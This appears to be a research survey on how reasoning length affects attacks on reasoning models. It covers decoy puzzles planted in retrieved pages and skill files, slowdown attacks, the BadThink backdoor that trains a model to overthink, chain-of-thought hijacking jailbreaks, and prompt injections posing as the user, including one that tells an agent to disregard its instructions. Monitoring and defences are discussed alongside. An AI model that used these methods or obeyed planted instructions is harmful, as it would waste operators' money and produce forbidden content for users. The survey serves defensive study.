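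Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports a different test, in which 1,053 paid human testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual, but developers doing their own work also approve 93% of permission requests.

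## Can an attacker make the model reason too much or too little?

An attacker can change how long a model reasons as well as what it concludes. Extra reasoning costs money and delays other users, and in some tests it has weakened refusals. Cutting the reasoning short can remove the check that would have caught an attack.

### A puzzle the user never sees

In *OVERTHINK*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) hid unrelated "decoy" problems in material that a model retrieves to answer a question. In one example, a user asks what year the first human landed on Mars. The model retrieves an article that contains the facts it needs, along with a long calculation and a pretext for doing it. The model works through the calculation in its chain of thought, then correctly tells the user that nobody has landed on Mars.

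The attacker replaces the text a model retrieves with a version that makes it write many more reasoning tokens for the same question, while the answer stays the same. Keeping the answer correct helps hide the attack, because a user who gets a correct answer has little reason to look further, and many services don't show the reasoning. On a free or flat-rate service, the operator pays for the extra tokens.

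A decoy also gives a permission check little to object to. Doing arithmetic breaks no rule, and the answer contains nothing harmful.

### Why a Sudoku costs more than an Olympiad problem

Kumar and colleagues first looked for problems that make models write a lot. These are the average numbers of reasoning tokens for three models:

| Problem | o1 | o1-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
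| Sudoku | 20,588 | 25,561 | 17,092 | 21,080 |
| Markov decision process (planning when outcomes are partly random) | 13,331 | 14,400 | 17,067 | 14,932 |
| ARC (visual pattern puzzles) | 14,170 | 9,978 | 9,452 | 11,200 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 6,259 | 7,916 | 12,595 | 8,923 |
| SimpleBench (everyday reasoning) | 1,645 | 800 | 3,646 | 2,030 |

An Olympiad problem is much harder than a Sudoku for most people, but it took less than half as many tokens. Kumar and colleagues suggest this is because models can check their work on a Sudoku. Each entry must satisfy simple rules, such as no digit repeating within a row, and when an entry fails, the model goes back and tries another. On an Olympiad problem, the model often can't tell whether a step is right, so it has less reason to backtrack and may settle on an answer sooner.

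They offer this as a hypothesis, and the table alone can't confirm it. A Sudoku has dozens of cells to fill, so it may simply take more steps. The gap also varies by model, with o1 using more than three times as many tokens on a Sudoku as on an Olympiad problem and R1 only about a third more. A better test would keep the number of steps constant and vary how easily the model can check them.

If the hypothesis is right, the attack depends on the self-check working properly. The model may check its work on the Sudoku correctly, but it also needs to check whether it should be solving a Sudoku at all. The models that Yang and colleagues tested with irrelevant planted thoughts often failed to make that second check.

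### What the extra reasoning costs

For their larger tests, Kumar and colleagues used Markov decision processes as decoys. On FreshQA, a set of factual questions answered from Wikipedia articles, a generic decoy raised o1's reasoning from 570 tokens to 7,150, a 13-fold increase. On SQuAD, which uses short passages, it raised the count from 160 to 7,440, a 46-fold increase. The decoy added roughly 7,000 tokens in both cases. The second ratio is larger because o1 normally uses so few reasoning tokens on SQuAD, so the number of added tokens is a better guide to cost than the ratio.

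Some combinations of model and task were much less affected. R1's reasoning rose only from 440 tokens to 600 on a task about assigning people to teams. By contrast, a decoy fitted to the page and optimised raised GPT-5's reasoning on FreshQA from 560 tokens to 15,500. Accuracy usually changed little, but Claude 3.7's fell from 80% to 66% on a set of murder mysteries.

To attack coding agents, the researchers put decoys in skill files, which tell an agent how to do a particular kind of job. Reasoning rose 2.8-fold in Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, 4.3-fold in Codex with GPT-5.4 and 12.7-fold in OpenCode with Kimi K2.6. All the resulting programs passed their tests. Some agents also wrote extra files to solve the decoy, so the reasoning count understates how much more they generated. Claude Code's output rose from 2,495 tokens to 10,545.

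Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used about 3,900 reasoning tokens per question under the generic attack. At its listed price in August 2026, $50 per million output tokens, the reasoning for one query cost

3,900 × $50 / 1,000,000 = $0.195

A 500-token chain, about what other models needed for these questions without a decoy, would cost 2.5 cents. So the attack would add about 17 cents per query, or $170,000 over a million queries.

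Claude 3.7 used only 1,710 tokens under the same attack, and Kumar and colleagues conclude that newer models are more vulnerable. The comparison uses total tokens under attack, so it doesn't show whether newer models are more vulnerable or just reason for longer in general, though the operator pays more in either case.

Setting the model to reason less only partly limits the attack. At o1's low-effort setting, a decoy raised the number of reasoning tokens from 350 to 4,940, compared with a rise from 810 to 10,180 at high effort. An attacked query used about half as many tokens at low effort, but the proportional increase was slightly larger (about 14-fold rather than 13-fold).

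### Removing the decoy can damage the answer

Kumar and colleagues tested three products that screen prompts for attacks: Lakera, GA Guard and Llama Guard. None flagged the decoys, which contain neither forbidden content nor the usual signs of a jailbreak.

The researchers then had GPT-4o remove retrieved text that was irrelevant to the question. This eliminated the extra reasoning caused by decoys written for a particular page, but accuracy fell from 60% to 30% because the attacker had tied the decoy to facts the model needed. With generic decoys, the model still wrote about six times its normal amount of reasoning and got every question wrong.

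Paraphrasing the retrieved text worked better. The amount of reasoning fell below normal for generic decoys and stayed at 1.5 times normal for tailored ones, with accuracy at 50% and 40% respectively. These accuracy figures are doubtful, because accuracy without any defence reportedly rose from 60% to 100% under attack. Even so, a filter that deletes useful facts along with the decoy lets the attacker succeed in another way, by making the model's answers less accurate.

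### Slowdown attacks in 2026

Later attacks do not rely on planted puzzles. In *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker is an ordinary user who sends short, natural-sounding questions. The researchers trained a model to write such questions and tested them on ten other models. Prompts averaging 181 tokens drew responses of 24,701 tokens from Claude 4.5, 21,646 from Gemini 3 and 6,783 from GPT-5. The average over all ten was 18,759. Real problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, drew 11,926, so anyone can make a model produce a long response just by asking hard questions.

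Hostile requests can use most of a service's computing time while making up a small part of its traffic. If a share f of requests is hostile and each takes r times as much computing time as an ordinary one, their share of the total is

f × r / (f × r + 1 − f)

In a simulation by Liu, Wang and colleagues, 10% of requests took 64.3% of the computing time, which implies that each took about 16 times as much as an ordinary request, on average. Throughput for everyone else fell by roughly half. The simulated service already limited each response to 32,000 tokens, but a limit high enough for hard problems still lets attackers use a lot of computing time.

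Other attacks place the trigger for extra reasoning in material that an agent encounters as it works. *CODE* (2026) plants contradictions in the documents a model retrieves, so that the model keeps trying to reconcile them. *OTora* (2026) induces agents to consult outside material that sets off long reasoning, again without making the agent fail its task. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) uses text in a robot's surroundings, and the main harm is delay. The text had to make the situation seem to need more thought, because arbitrary text didn't reliably slow the robot's model.

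In *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026), the attacker controls a tool that the agent calls. The altered tool causes a long series of exchanges with the agent, which raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times while the agent still completed its task. The tests ran in an emulator with one tool at a time, so costs in a real product may differ. But the attack exposes a weakness in limits on single responses, because an agent can stay under the limit each time and still reach a very large total.

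### Training a model to overthink

In *BadThink*, Liu, Li and colleagues train the model to reason too much by poisoning its fine-tuning examples. In each poisoned example, the question contains a trigger phrase, and a long, fluent passage precedes the normal reasoning. The passage sounds relevant but contains no step towards the answer. The resulting backdoor usually does little harm to the model's ordinary accuracy.

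With the longest passages, reasoning chains grew 11- to 18-fold on MATH-500 and 51- to 64-fold on GSM8K, whose easier questions normally need less reasoning. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models kept their accuracy on GSM8K, but two smaller models lost more than 80% of theirs, which would make the attack easy to notice. Poisoning 10% of the examples was enough to make the trigger work every time. That is a lot of data for an outsider to corrupt, though *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, describes an earlier attack that needed less than 1%. That attack made a triggered model write endlessly, and the behaviour survived later safety training.

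On one 14-billion-parameter model, the backdoor made 94% of chains at least twice as long as usual, while an *OVERTHINK* decoy did so in 20% of runs. The test used mathematics problems, whose chains are already long, so doubling them takes a bigger decoy than on a simple factual question. A small model may also be more likely to ignore the decoy. Access to training gives an attacker more reliable control, but a decoy planted on a web page can affect many models without that access.

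BadThink also differs from a Sudoku because the triggered model doesn't need a problem to check. It has learned to produce text that resembles careful thought.

### "Think less" and "nerd sniping"

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini on average resisted many attacks better when they reasoned for longer. It also describes two ways to undermine that benefit.

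In a "think less" attack, the attacker gets the model to stop reasoning early. Human testers found a prompt that did this, and the researchers combined it with 64 examples of a model giving the attacker's preferred answer. The combination succeeded more often than the examples alone. It worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview, and it shortened o1-mini's reasoning considerably. Most other attacks in the study barely changed the length of the reasoning, so they must have succeeded in some other way.

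"Nerd sniping" is slang for distracting a technically minded person with an interesting problem. Zaremba and colleagues use the term for when a model reasons far longer than a task warrants and gets caught in unproductive loops. They compared reasoning chains produced at the same requested level of reasoning, which still vary in length. At every level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on average among the longest 5% of chains than among those of median length. In some runs, an automated attacker also found such distractions on its own.

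This can be true even if more reasoning helps on average. Suppose an attack succeeds 20% of the time at a low setting. At a higher setting, it succeeds in 4% of the ordinary chains and in 30% of the longest 5%. The overall rate at the higher setting is

0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 30% = 5.3%

The operator is right to choose the higher setting. But an attacker who can push a particular chain into the longest 5% has odds closer to 30%, which the average doesn't reflect.

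The comparison also doesn't prove that the extra length caused the failures. A strong attack may leave the model going back and forth between the attacker's instructions and its own rules, which would both lengthen the chain and make failure more likely. In that case, cutting the chain short might not help.

One way to separate the two is to stop the same chain at different points. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) does this for ordinary questions. It cuts a chain after each step, has the model answer several times from that point, and records the share of correct answers, P(k), after k steps. If k* is the earliest point with the highest share and n is the last step, the accuracy lost to overthinking is

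P(k*) − P(n)

If a model answers correctly nine times out of ten after step 6 but six times out of ten after step 20, it has lost 30 percentage points by continuing. This loss can never be negative, and with few answers at each point, one point will look best by luck, so small losses mean little. Researchers could use the same method on attacks by counting compromised answers instead of wrong ones.

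### Long, harmless reasoning before a harmful request

The attacks so far mostly waste computation, but *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that uses long reasoning to get forbidden answers. Its prompts had the model solve a demanding but harmless puzzle before it reached a harmful request. On 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, the attack succeeded 99% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94% on o4-mini, 100% on Grok 3 Mini and 94% on Claude 4 Sonnet. These aren't success rates for a single try, because another model adaptively rewrote the prompts.

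A simpler experiment on s1-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, first suggested that the length of reasoning mattered. The model complied with 27% of harmful requests when the researchers cut its reasoning to almost nothing, 51% when it reasoned normally and 80% when the prompt encouraged it to reason for longer. The prompts also differed in their instructions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length. The main attack has a similar problem, because it blended the request into the puzzle, and this disguise may account for part of its success.

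### Can a refusal be diluted?

Zhao, Fu and colleagues propose that a long chain dilutes the signal that leads a model to refuse. They looked for this signal in Qwen3-14B by comparing its average hidden states on harmful and harmless instructions. The difference between the averages gives a direction, v, in the space of hidden states. The strength of the signal is the component of the last token's hidden state, h, along that direction:

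refusal component = h · v

Removing the direction from the model's hidden states raised compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it cut compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%.

The proposed link with length is attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Each attention head (one of many parallel units in a layer) distributes weights that add up to one across all the tokens so far. If a harmful request has 50 tokens, the rest of the context has N, and each request token gets w times the weight of any other, the request's share of attention is

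50w / (50w + N)

| Other tokens (N) | Request's share if all tokens get equal weight (w = 1) | Request's share if its tokens get ten times the weight (w = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| 47,000 | 0.1% | 1.1% |

An attention head that heavily favours the request can still draw almost everything from the puzzle. It can avoid this dilution by focusing more sharply, but to keep a third of its attention on the request among 47,000 other tokens, it would have to give each request token 470 times the weight of any other token.

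To test the idea, the researchers gave Qwen3-14B the same puzzle and request but varied the amount of puzzle reasoning from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. As the reasoning grew, the refusal component fell for harmful requests, most clearly in the later layers, but changed little for harmless ones. gpt-oss-20b showed the same pattern more weakly and over a shorter range. In ten successful attacks on Qwen3-14B, the model was attending mostly to its harmless reasoning when it began the harmful part of its answer.

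The researchers also divided the attention on the harmful request by the attention on the puzzle's original text. This ratio fell 17%, from 0.190 at 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 0.158 at 4,000. The model must also have shifted its attention from the request towards the puzzle, perhaps because it had been working on the puzzle. Both passages are in the prompt, so if the extra reasoning had only taken attention from everything before it, both would have lost the same proportion and the ratio would have stayed constant.

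Finally, the researchers switched off six of the attention heads whose focus on the request declined most as the reasoning chain grew longer. This reduced the refusal component more than switching off six random heads did, so these heads help produce it. A stronger test would restore their attention to the request during a long chain and see whether the model began refusing again. Without that test, it is plausible but not fully shown that the loss of attention causes the loss of refusals.

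Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, tried a similar correction on a different failure, in which attacks push a model into endless repetition. During these attacks, they shifted attention in five open-weight models back towards the pattern seen in normal reasoning. The share of runs that ended in a loop fell from 37.0% to 27.2%. So attention helps to sustain at least one kind of runaway reasoning, though the correction did not prevent most of the loops.

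Newer models have had little testing against this attack. The May 2026 version of *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* reports success rates on GPT-5-mini of 72% at minimal reasoning effort, 76% at low effort and 68% at high effort. With 50 requests per setting, these rates differ by only a few requests, so reasoning effort had no clear effect. The rates are lower than the 94–100% on older closed models but still high. The study includes none of the frontier models of late 2026. The researchers warned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI before publishing, so later models may resist the attack better.

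### Using length as an alarm

Unusual reasoning length is one of the few signs of attack that an operator can detect without interpreting or trusting what the model writes, because it only requires counting tokens. Zaremba and colleagues point out that a monitor could flag a "think less" attack because the model does so little reasoning. The operator can then run the request again with more reasoning, having spent almost nothing on the first attempt. When an attack makes the model reason too long, the operator has already paid for much of the excess by the time a monitor flags it.

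Long chains are also harder to judge because difficult questions produce them. An alarm set above the 11,926 tokens that an AIME problem typically takes would miss Fable 5 using 3,900 tokens on a simple factual question. To catch that, the alarm would have to compare the chain's length with the normal length for that question. Checking the text as well as the length doesn't necessarily help. A detector that examined both the input and the output flagged 1.6% of the *ReasoningBomb* questions given to Qwen3-32B and 1.1% of genuine AIME problems.

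A backdoored model is easier to spot by the length of its reasoning than by its style. A classifier given features such as vocabulary and sentence length distinguished BadThink's chains from clean ones with 67% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. On school arithmetic, an operator who has a clean model for comparison can spot a chain fifty times its usual length without a classifier.

Kumar and colleagues suggest setting the thinking budget from the user's question alone, before the model reads any retrieved text. A hostile page then can't increase the budget. They didn't test this. Such a budget would cut off legitimate work when a short question refers to a long or complicated document, and it wouldn't help when the user is the attacker. For agents, the budget would have to cover the whole task, including every tool call, to stop an attack like the one in *Beyond Max Tokens*.

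A provider with access to the model's internals can monitor its attention patterns as well as the length of its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from these patterns whether a model was answering directly, reflecting usefully, reflecting too much or looping. It was right 89.8% of the time on average. On questions with a missing premise, which can make a model loop, the classifier's estimated chance of trouble rose above 50% after about 450 tokens, while repetition began after about 4,450. Those timings come only from successful attacks, so they can't be used to tell how often the same threshold would interrupt useful reasoning. Customers who use a model through a commercial service can't see its attention patterns and have to rely on token counts.

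## When does more reasoning make a model harder to attack?

Extra reasoning has protected models best when it was clear what the rule was and which text to distrust. In January 2025 tests that met both conditions, attacks on OpenAI's first reasoning models almost always failed once the models reasoned for long enough. More reasoning helped much less when it was debatable whether the rules allowed a request, and in a 2026 test of agents it made some models easier to attack.

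### Teaching a model the rules

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues for reasoning as a defence. It attributes many safety failures to two features of earlier training. Models had to respond without first thinking through borderline requests. Developers also used written rules to pick good example answers but trained models only on the examples, so the models had to infer the rules.

Deliberative alignment trains a model to recall the rules and apply them in its chain of thought. OpenAI used it on its o-series reasoning models, in four steps:

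1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety examples.
2. Give the model a request, x, together with the safety rules that cover it, s. Record the chain and answer it writes, and keep the examples that a grading model with access to the rules scores well.
3. Delete the rules from the prompts in those examples, and fine-tune the model on what is left.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which the grading model rewards answers that follow the rules.

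The model learns the rules in the third step. The examples come from P(y_cot, y_resp | s, x), and fine-tuning moves P(y_cot, y_resp | x) towards that distribution. To produce the same reasoning without seeing the rules, s, the model has to learn what they contain. An attacker can't edit rules that a model has memorised, but the model still has to apply them in a chain of thought that also depends on the attacker's text.

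This approach might work against attacks that weren't in the training data, because a disguise can change how a request looks without changing which rule covers it. In OpenAI's example, a user asks, in a simple cipher, how to take payments that the police can't trace. A model that has only learned to refuse requests resembling its training examples may not recognize this one, because the letters are scrambled. o1 decodes the message in its chain of thought, identifies the user's attempt to trick it, cites the rule against helping people break the law, and refuses.

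*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* offers evidence that ordinary refusal training leaves some of a model's knowledge unused. When the researchers sampled several answers to an unfamiliar jailbreak and took the best one, safety improved significantly as the number of samples grew. The models could evidently answer safely, but they did so inconsistently because refusal training had taught them to rely on superficial cues.

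OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and also refused fewer harmless requests. Those models differ from o1 in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deliberation. The training also has limits, since the fabricated reasoning that Ye and colleagues tested usually worked on o4-mini, a later o-series model. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes how other groups have since adapted the method by having a stronger model write the example reasoning chains for a weaker one.

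### Giving the same model more time

Zaremba and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning time more directly by varying how long o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned. They didn't train the models against the attacks or tell them what form the attacks would take.

In the simplest test, each prompt contained a math problem, a marked span of untrusted text, and an instruction to ignore that text. The attacker could write anything in the span except its closing marker. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer, so a simple program could check whether an attack had worked.

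Some attacks filled the span with examples of the behaviour the attacker wanted. In others, a second model revised the text over up to 25 attempts. Longer attacks succeeded more often, but for an attack of any given length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In one chain, the model's reasoning raised the option of following the examples, which all pointed to 42. It then identified them as part of the span the model had to ignore, and the model correctly multiplied 66 by 53.

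Attack success didn't always fall steadily as the model reasoned more. When the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the correct answer, success rose at first. The researchers think that a model with very little time to reason couldn't follow the attacker's pattern.

They also tested an attacker with access to the model's internals, who could replace words in the span with lists of numbers optimised to produce the wrong answer. Longer reasoning still helped on nearly every task, but when the numbers could be any size, a few lists brought the attack's success rate close to 100%. Ordinary users of a hosted model can't mount this attack.

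A more realistic test used web pages. The researchers gave the model a factual question and a page that contained the answer. They had added instructions to the page telling the model to output a particular word instead. In most settings, the attack's success rate fell to zero as reasoning increased. But the attacker only added instructions and didn't change the facts on the page, so a model that ignores every instruction on a page would pass this test even if it would accept a false date planted there.

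### Human attackers had to work twice as hard

Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they were testing. They looked for prompts that would make it break its rules on erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremism and self-harm, and collected 20 successful prompts at each level. The researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels, which gave 80 transferred prompts per level.

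| Measure | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of transferred prompts | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

If every attempt had the same chance of success, p, an attacker would need 1/p attempts on average. The figures for the lowest and highest levels would then correspond to success rates of 9.1% and 4.4% per attempt. Over 20 attempts, an attacker would succeed about 85% of the time at the lowest level and 60% at the highest. These estimates are rough because human testers learn as they go, but the gain is much smaller than in the arithmetic test.

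The results for transferred prompts probably overstate the benefit of more reasoning. At the lowest reasoning level, the model was tested only on prompts that had worked at higher levels, while at the highest level it was tested only on prompts that had worked at lower ones. If prompts that work at a higher level tend to be stronger, the test was harder at the lowest level. The results for the top three levels differ by only one or two prompts out of 80.

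### Clear rules and debatable ones

Zaremba and colleagues call a task unambiguous when there is a simple way to tell whether the attacker succeeded. Success is often harder to judge for harmful requests. For example, the model refused a request from the StrongREJECT set to explain how to plagiarise academic work without getting caught. When the researchers asked instead how people had done this in the past, the model gave a general description of copying and uncredited paraphrase. The automatic grader counted that as a successful attack, although the researchers saw nothing illegal in the response.

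The original requests succeeded less than 5% of the time when the attacker filled the prompt with examples of compliance. The versions that asked about the past succeeded up to 25% of the time, and more reasoning gave no clear protection. An automated attacker that could rewrite the requests freely did better still, succeeding within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. It usually began by removing any sign of harmful intent.

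The researchers attribute this mainly to a mismatch between the grader and OpenAI's policies. A model that applied those policies perfectly would still fail the test wherever the grader was stricter. The results therefore don't show whether reasoning handles ambiguous rules badly or the test measured a disagreement over what the rules should be. Either way, the attacker got information relevant to the original request.

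More reasoning helped against 35 known jailbreaks, which the researchers combined with 60 requests that clearly broke OpenAI's rules. They averaged the safety scores of the worst tenth of responses to each request, and this average rose almost steadily with more reasoning. Longer reasoning may help a model recognize a disguised request when that request clearly breaks a rule. If the attacker changes the request until it is unclear whether it breaks a rule, a correct reading of the rules may allow it.

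### Four conditions for a safe answer

Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions that a model must meet to respond safely under attack. Their results indicate that more reasoning helps with the fourth, but they didn't study the first three. They compare the model to a judge, who may rule better with more time but depends on someone else to write a clear law. The arithmetic test nearly met the first three conditions in advance, which an ordinary application seldom does.

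| Condition | How the arithmetic test met it | How an attacker can undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can separate the parts of its context, including data and instructions | Markers showed exactly which text to distrust | Text on a web page imitates the user or the model's own reasoning |
| Rules exist that settle what to do | One instruction covered every attack | The request falls into a gap between rules |
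| The model knows the rules | The prompt stated the instruction | An email supplies a false rule where the operator gave none |
| The model can apply the rules to unfamiliar cases | The researchers varied this by allowing more reasoning | A long puzzle draws attention away from the harmful request |

Separating data from instructions matters most for agents, because they read so much text that other people wrote. Edelman and colleagues found that even recent models often fail at this when requests are hidden in tool output. If a model mistakes such a request for the user's, it may reason carefully about its duty to the user and conclude that it should comply. More reasoning can correct this only if it leads the model to question who wrote the text.

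### The same pattern in open models

Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, including versions of DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Phi. They set thinking budgets between 100 and 16,000 tokens. When a model reached its budget, they ended the chain and made it answer. If it tried to finish early, they added a word that prompted it to keep going. These are approximate results for two of the models, judged only by their final answers:

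| Test | Model | Resisted at 100 tokens | Resisted at 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring an unrelated instruction hidden in data | QwQ-32B | 35% | 75% |
| Keeping a secret key from the prompt | QwQ-32B | 60% | 80% |
| Refusing harmful requests | Qwen3-8B | 70% | 70% |

As QwQ-32B reasoned for longer, the success rate of prompt injection fell from about 65% to 25%. Wu and colleagues attribute most of this improvement to their own prompts, which explicitly told the model not to follow other instructions in the data. With more tokens, the model was more likely to recognise that the rule applied and act on it. They suggest that harmful requests are inherently more ambiguous, so longer reasoning helps less with them. The pattern matches the results on o1, but it was very different when Wu and colleagues judged what the models wrote in their reasoning chains.

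A limit of 100 tokens, about 75 words, will cut off most reasoning models before they finish. The improvement therefore comes partly from letting the model complete its reasoning, and it doesn't show that reasoning for longer than usual helps.

### An average that depends on the mix of attacks

Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025), in *Weakest Link in the Chain*, compared three reasoning models with three related models that don't reason before they answer. They ran 35 attack tests on each. On average, the attacks succeeded 42.51% of the time on the reasoning models and 45.53% on the others, but the results varied widely by type of attack:

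| Type of attack | Number of tests | Models without reasoning | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play jailbreaks | 17 | 37.6% | 41.5% |
| Prompt injection | 6 | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| Requests for malicious software | 4 | 84.4% | 65.5% |
| Web scripts that could attack a reader's browser | 4 | 33.1% | 4.4% |
| Control codes that could hijack a terminal | 2 | 49.4% | 53.2% |
| Hostile text added to the end of a prompt | 1 | 7.7% | 29.9% |
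| Jailbreaks refined by another model | 1 | 30.8% | 63.0% |

Nearly half of the tests were role-play jailbreaks, so they dominate the average. Giving each of the seven types equal weight reverses the result, with attack success rates of 45.1% for the reasoning models and 44.4% for the others. But this average is no more reliable, because two of the types have only one test each. The small overall difference is therefore weak evidence about whether reasoning helps.

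The largest improvements came where the output itself was recognisably dangerous, such as a hostile script. The largest losses also varied by model. Jailbreaks refined by another model succeeded 3.7% of the time on DeepSeek-V3 and 81.5% on its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. In the Llama-based pair, they succeeded 48.1% of the time on the non-reasoning model and 25.9% on the reasoning model.

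The models in each pair also differed in ways other than reasoning. The Llama-based reasoning model had 49 billion parameters while its counterpart had 70 billion, and QwQ-32B's counterpart specialised in programming. Further training may also have changed how the models handled malicious code or jailbreaks, independently of reasoning.

### Does reasoning help most when a model is already robust?

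More reasoning did little against attacks that altered images. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that it reduced the attacks' success rate from 46% to 39% on a version of o1 that accepts images. They propose the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH) as an explanation. It predicts that extra computation while answering protects a model more when its training data better reflects the components of the attacked input. In practice, models that already resist an attack fairly well should gain the most.

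The idea is that a model can only apply a rule to an input it can interpret, so if altered pixels give it a false impression of an image, further reasoning will start from that impression. One altered photograph in the researchers' tests showed a weevil, a beetle with a distinctive snout. An ordinary model mentioned the snout four times in its reasoning, but concluded that it was absent and gave the wrong answer. After the researchers trained the image-processing part of that model to resist such changes, the model's reasoning mentioned the snout 28 times.

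McDonald and colleagues tested the hypothesis on three related models that had received no, light or heavy training on attacked images. The prompt asked for an object's shape, colour or texture and told the model to trust a written description over the image. They included that passage up to five times and counted how many rounds of optimisation an attacker needed to force a wrong answer.

| Training on attacked images | Small image changes, no passage → five copies | Large image changes, no passage → five copies |
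|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 → 7.0 rounds | 6.2 → 7.4 rounds |
| Light | 18.8 → 27.2 rounds | 6.7 → 9.2 rounds |
| Heavy | No success within 100 rounds | 25.4 → 63.2 rounds |

The passage helped the heavily trained model most. It helped the lightly trained model much more against small changes than against larger ones, and the small changes were closer to those in its training. Both results fit the hypothesis. Repeating part of a prompt does make the model process more text, but it is a crude substitute for reasoning.

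A second test used actual reasoning on 200 altered photographs. Writing out a chain of thought raised accuracy by 6.5 percentage points for the untrained model, 9.5 for the lightly trained one and 11 for the heavily trained one. McDonald and colleagues count only the last two gains as real, because the first narrowly missed their threshold for statistical significance. But the gap between 6.5 and 9.5 points amounts to only six photographs, so this test can't show that the more robust models gained more.

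The weevil experiment is more convincing because it compared two versions of one reasoning model. Thousands of tokens of reasoning significantly improved the model's resistance only after it had been trained on attacked images. All these tests used images, though. A model that mistakes a web page for its user may have a comparable problem with text, but McDonald and colleagues didn't test prompt injections on web pages.

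### More effort, slightly fewer successes

Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that extra reasoning gave GPT-5.6-Terra, a 2026 model from OpenAI, only a small benefit. In *Climbing the Hill*, they trained another model to write prompt injections against GPT-5.6-Terra set to medium reasoning effort. They then tested the same attacker against GPT-5.6-Terra at low, medium and high effort, on 560 cases in which an agent was shopping, managing code or doing everyday tasks.

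| Reasoning effort | Success rate per attempt | At least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 19.4% | 48.4% |
| Medium | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| High | 17.6% | 43.6% |

Raising reasoning effort from low to high prevented about one in eleven of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. It didn't help on the coding tasks, where 30.6% of attack attempts succeeded at low effort and 31.4% at high. All three effort settings included some reasoning, so the test can't rule out a larger benefit from using some reasoning instead of none.

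If every attempt at low effort had an independent 19.4% chance of succeeding, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in ten attempts in about 88% of cases. The actual figure was 48.4%, so the successes must have been concentrated in certain cases. Some tasks were probably vulnerable almost every time, and further reasoning did little to protect them.

These results are less encouraging than those for o1, but the attacker was also stronger because it had learned from repeated trials against this model. The web-page test on o1 used a fixed set of planted instructions, which is much easier to defend against.

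### When reasoning reopens the decision

In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of turning on a model's reasoning. They used AgentDojo, in which agents handle tasks such as banking and office messages. Their injection posed as a message from the user. They restarted each agent several times from the moment it first read the injection and recorded how often it obeyed.

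| Model | Tasks | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Banking, Slack, office work and travel | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-14B | Banking | 94% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | Banking | 6% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Banking and Slack | 62% | 80% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Banking and Slack | 13% | 12% |

Reasoning protected both Qwen models and made Nemotron and Gemini much easier to attack. To find out why, the researchers measured how much of the outcome was already fixed when the agent read the injection. Let p(z) be the chance that an agent obeys in situation z, and let ȳ be the average of p(z) over all situations. The fixed share is

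V = Var[p(z)] / (ȳ(1 − ȳ))

V is 1 if the situation fully determines whether an agent obeys, as when it always obeys in half of the situations and never in the other half. V is 0 if the agent has a 50% chance of obeying in every situation, because the outcome then depends entirely on what it writes next. For Qwen3-8B, V was 0.91 without reasoning, so the model decided almost immediately whether to obey. With reasoning, V fell to 0.62, so the decision depended more on what the model wrote next.

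Reopening a decision can help the attacker as well as the defender. Jia and colleagues suggest that the agent weighs two requests that both seem to come from its user. When an injection openly told the agent to disregard its earlier instructions, V fell only from 0.94 to 0.88, though the agent reasoned for about as long. The subject of the reasoning therefore seems to matter more than its length. Jia and colleagues haven't tested their explanation directly, but it fits the first of Zaremba and colleagues' conditions, since an agent that can't tell who is speaking has a real conflict to resolve.

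Nemotron was the hardest model to attack with reasoning off, but it lost the most robustness with reasoning on. Qwen3-14B was the easiest to attack with reasoning off and gained the most. These results don't fit the simple idea that robust models gain most from reasoning. However, a low attack success rate isn't a pure measure of robustness, because it can also mean that a weak agent failed to carry out the attacker's task. The formal version of RICH concerns training data, which this experiment didn't examine.

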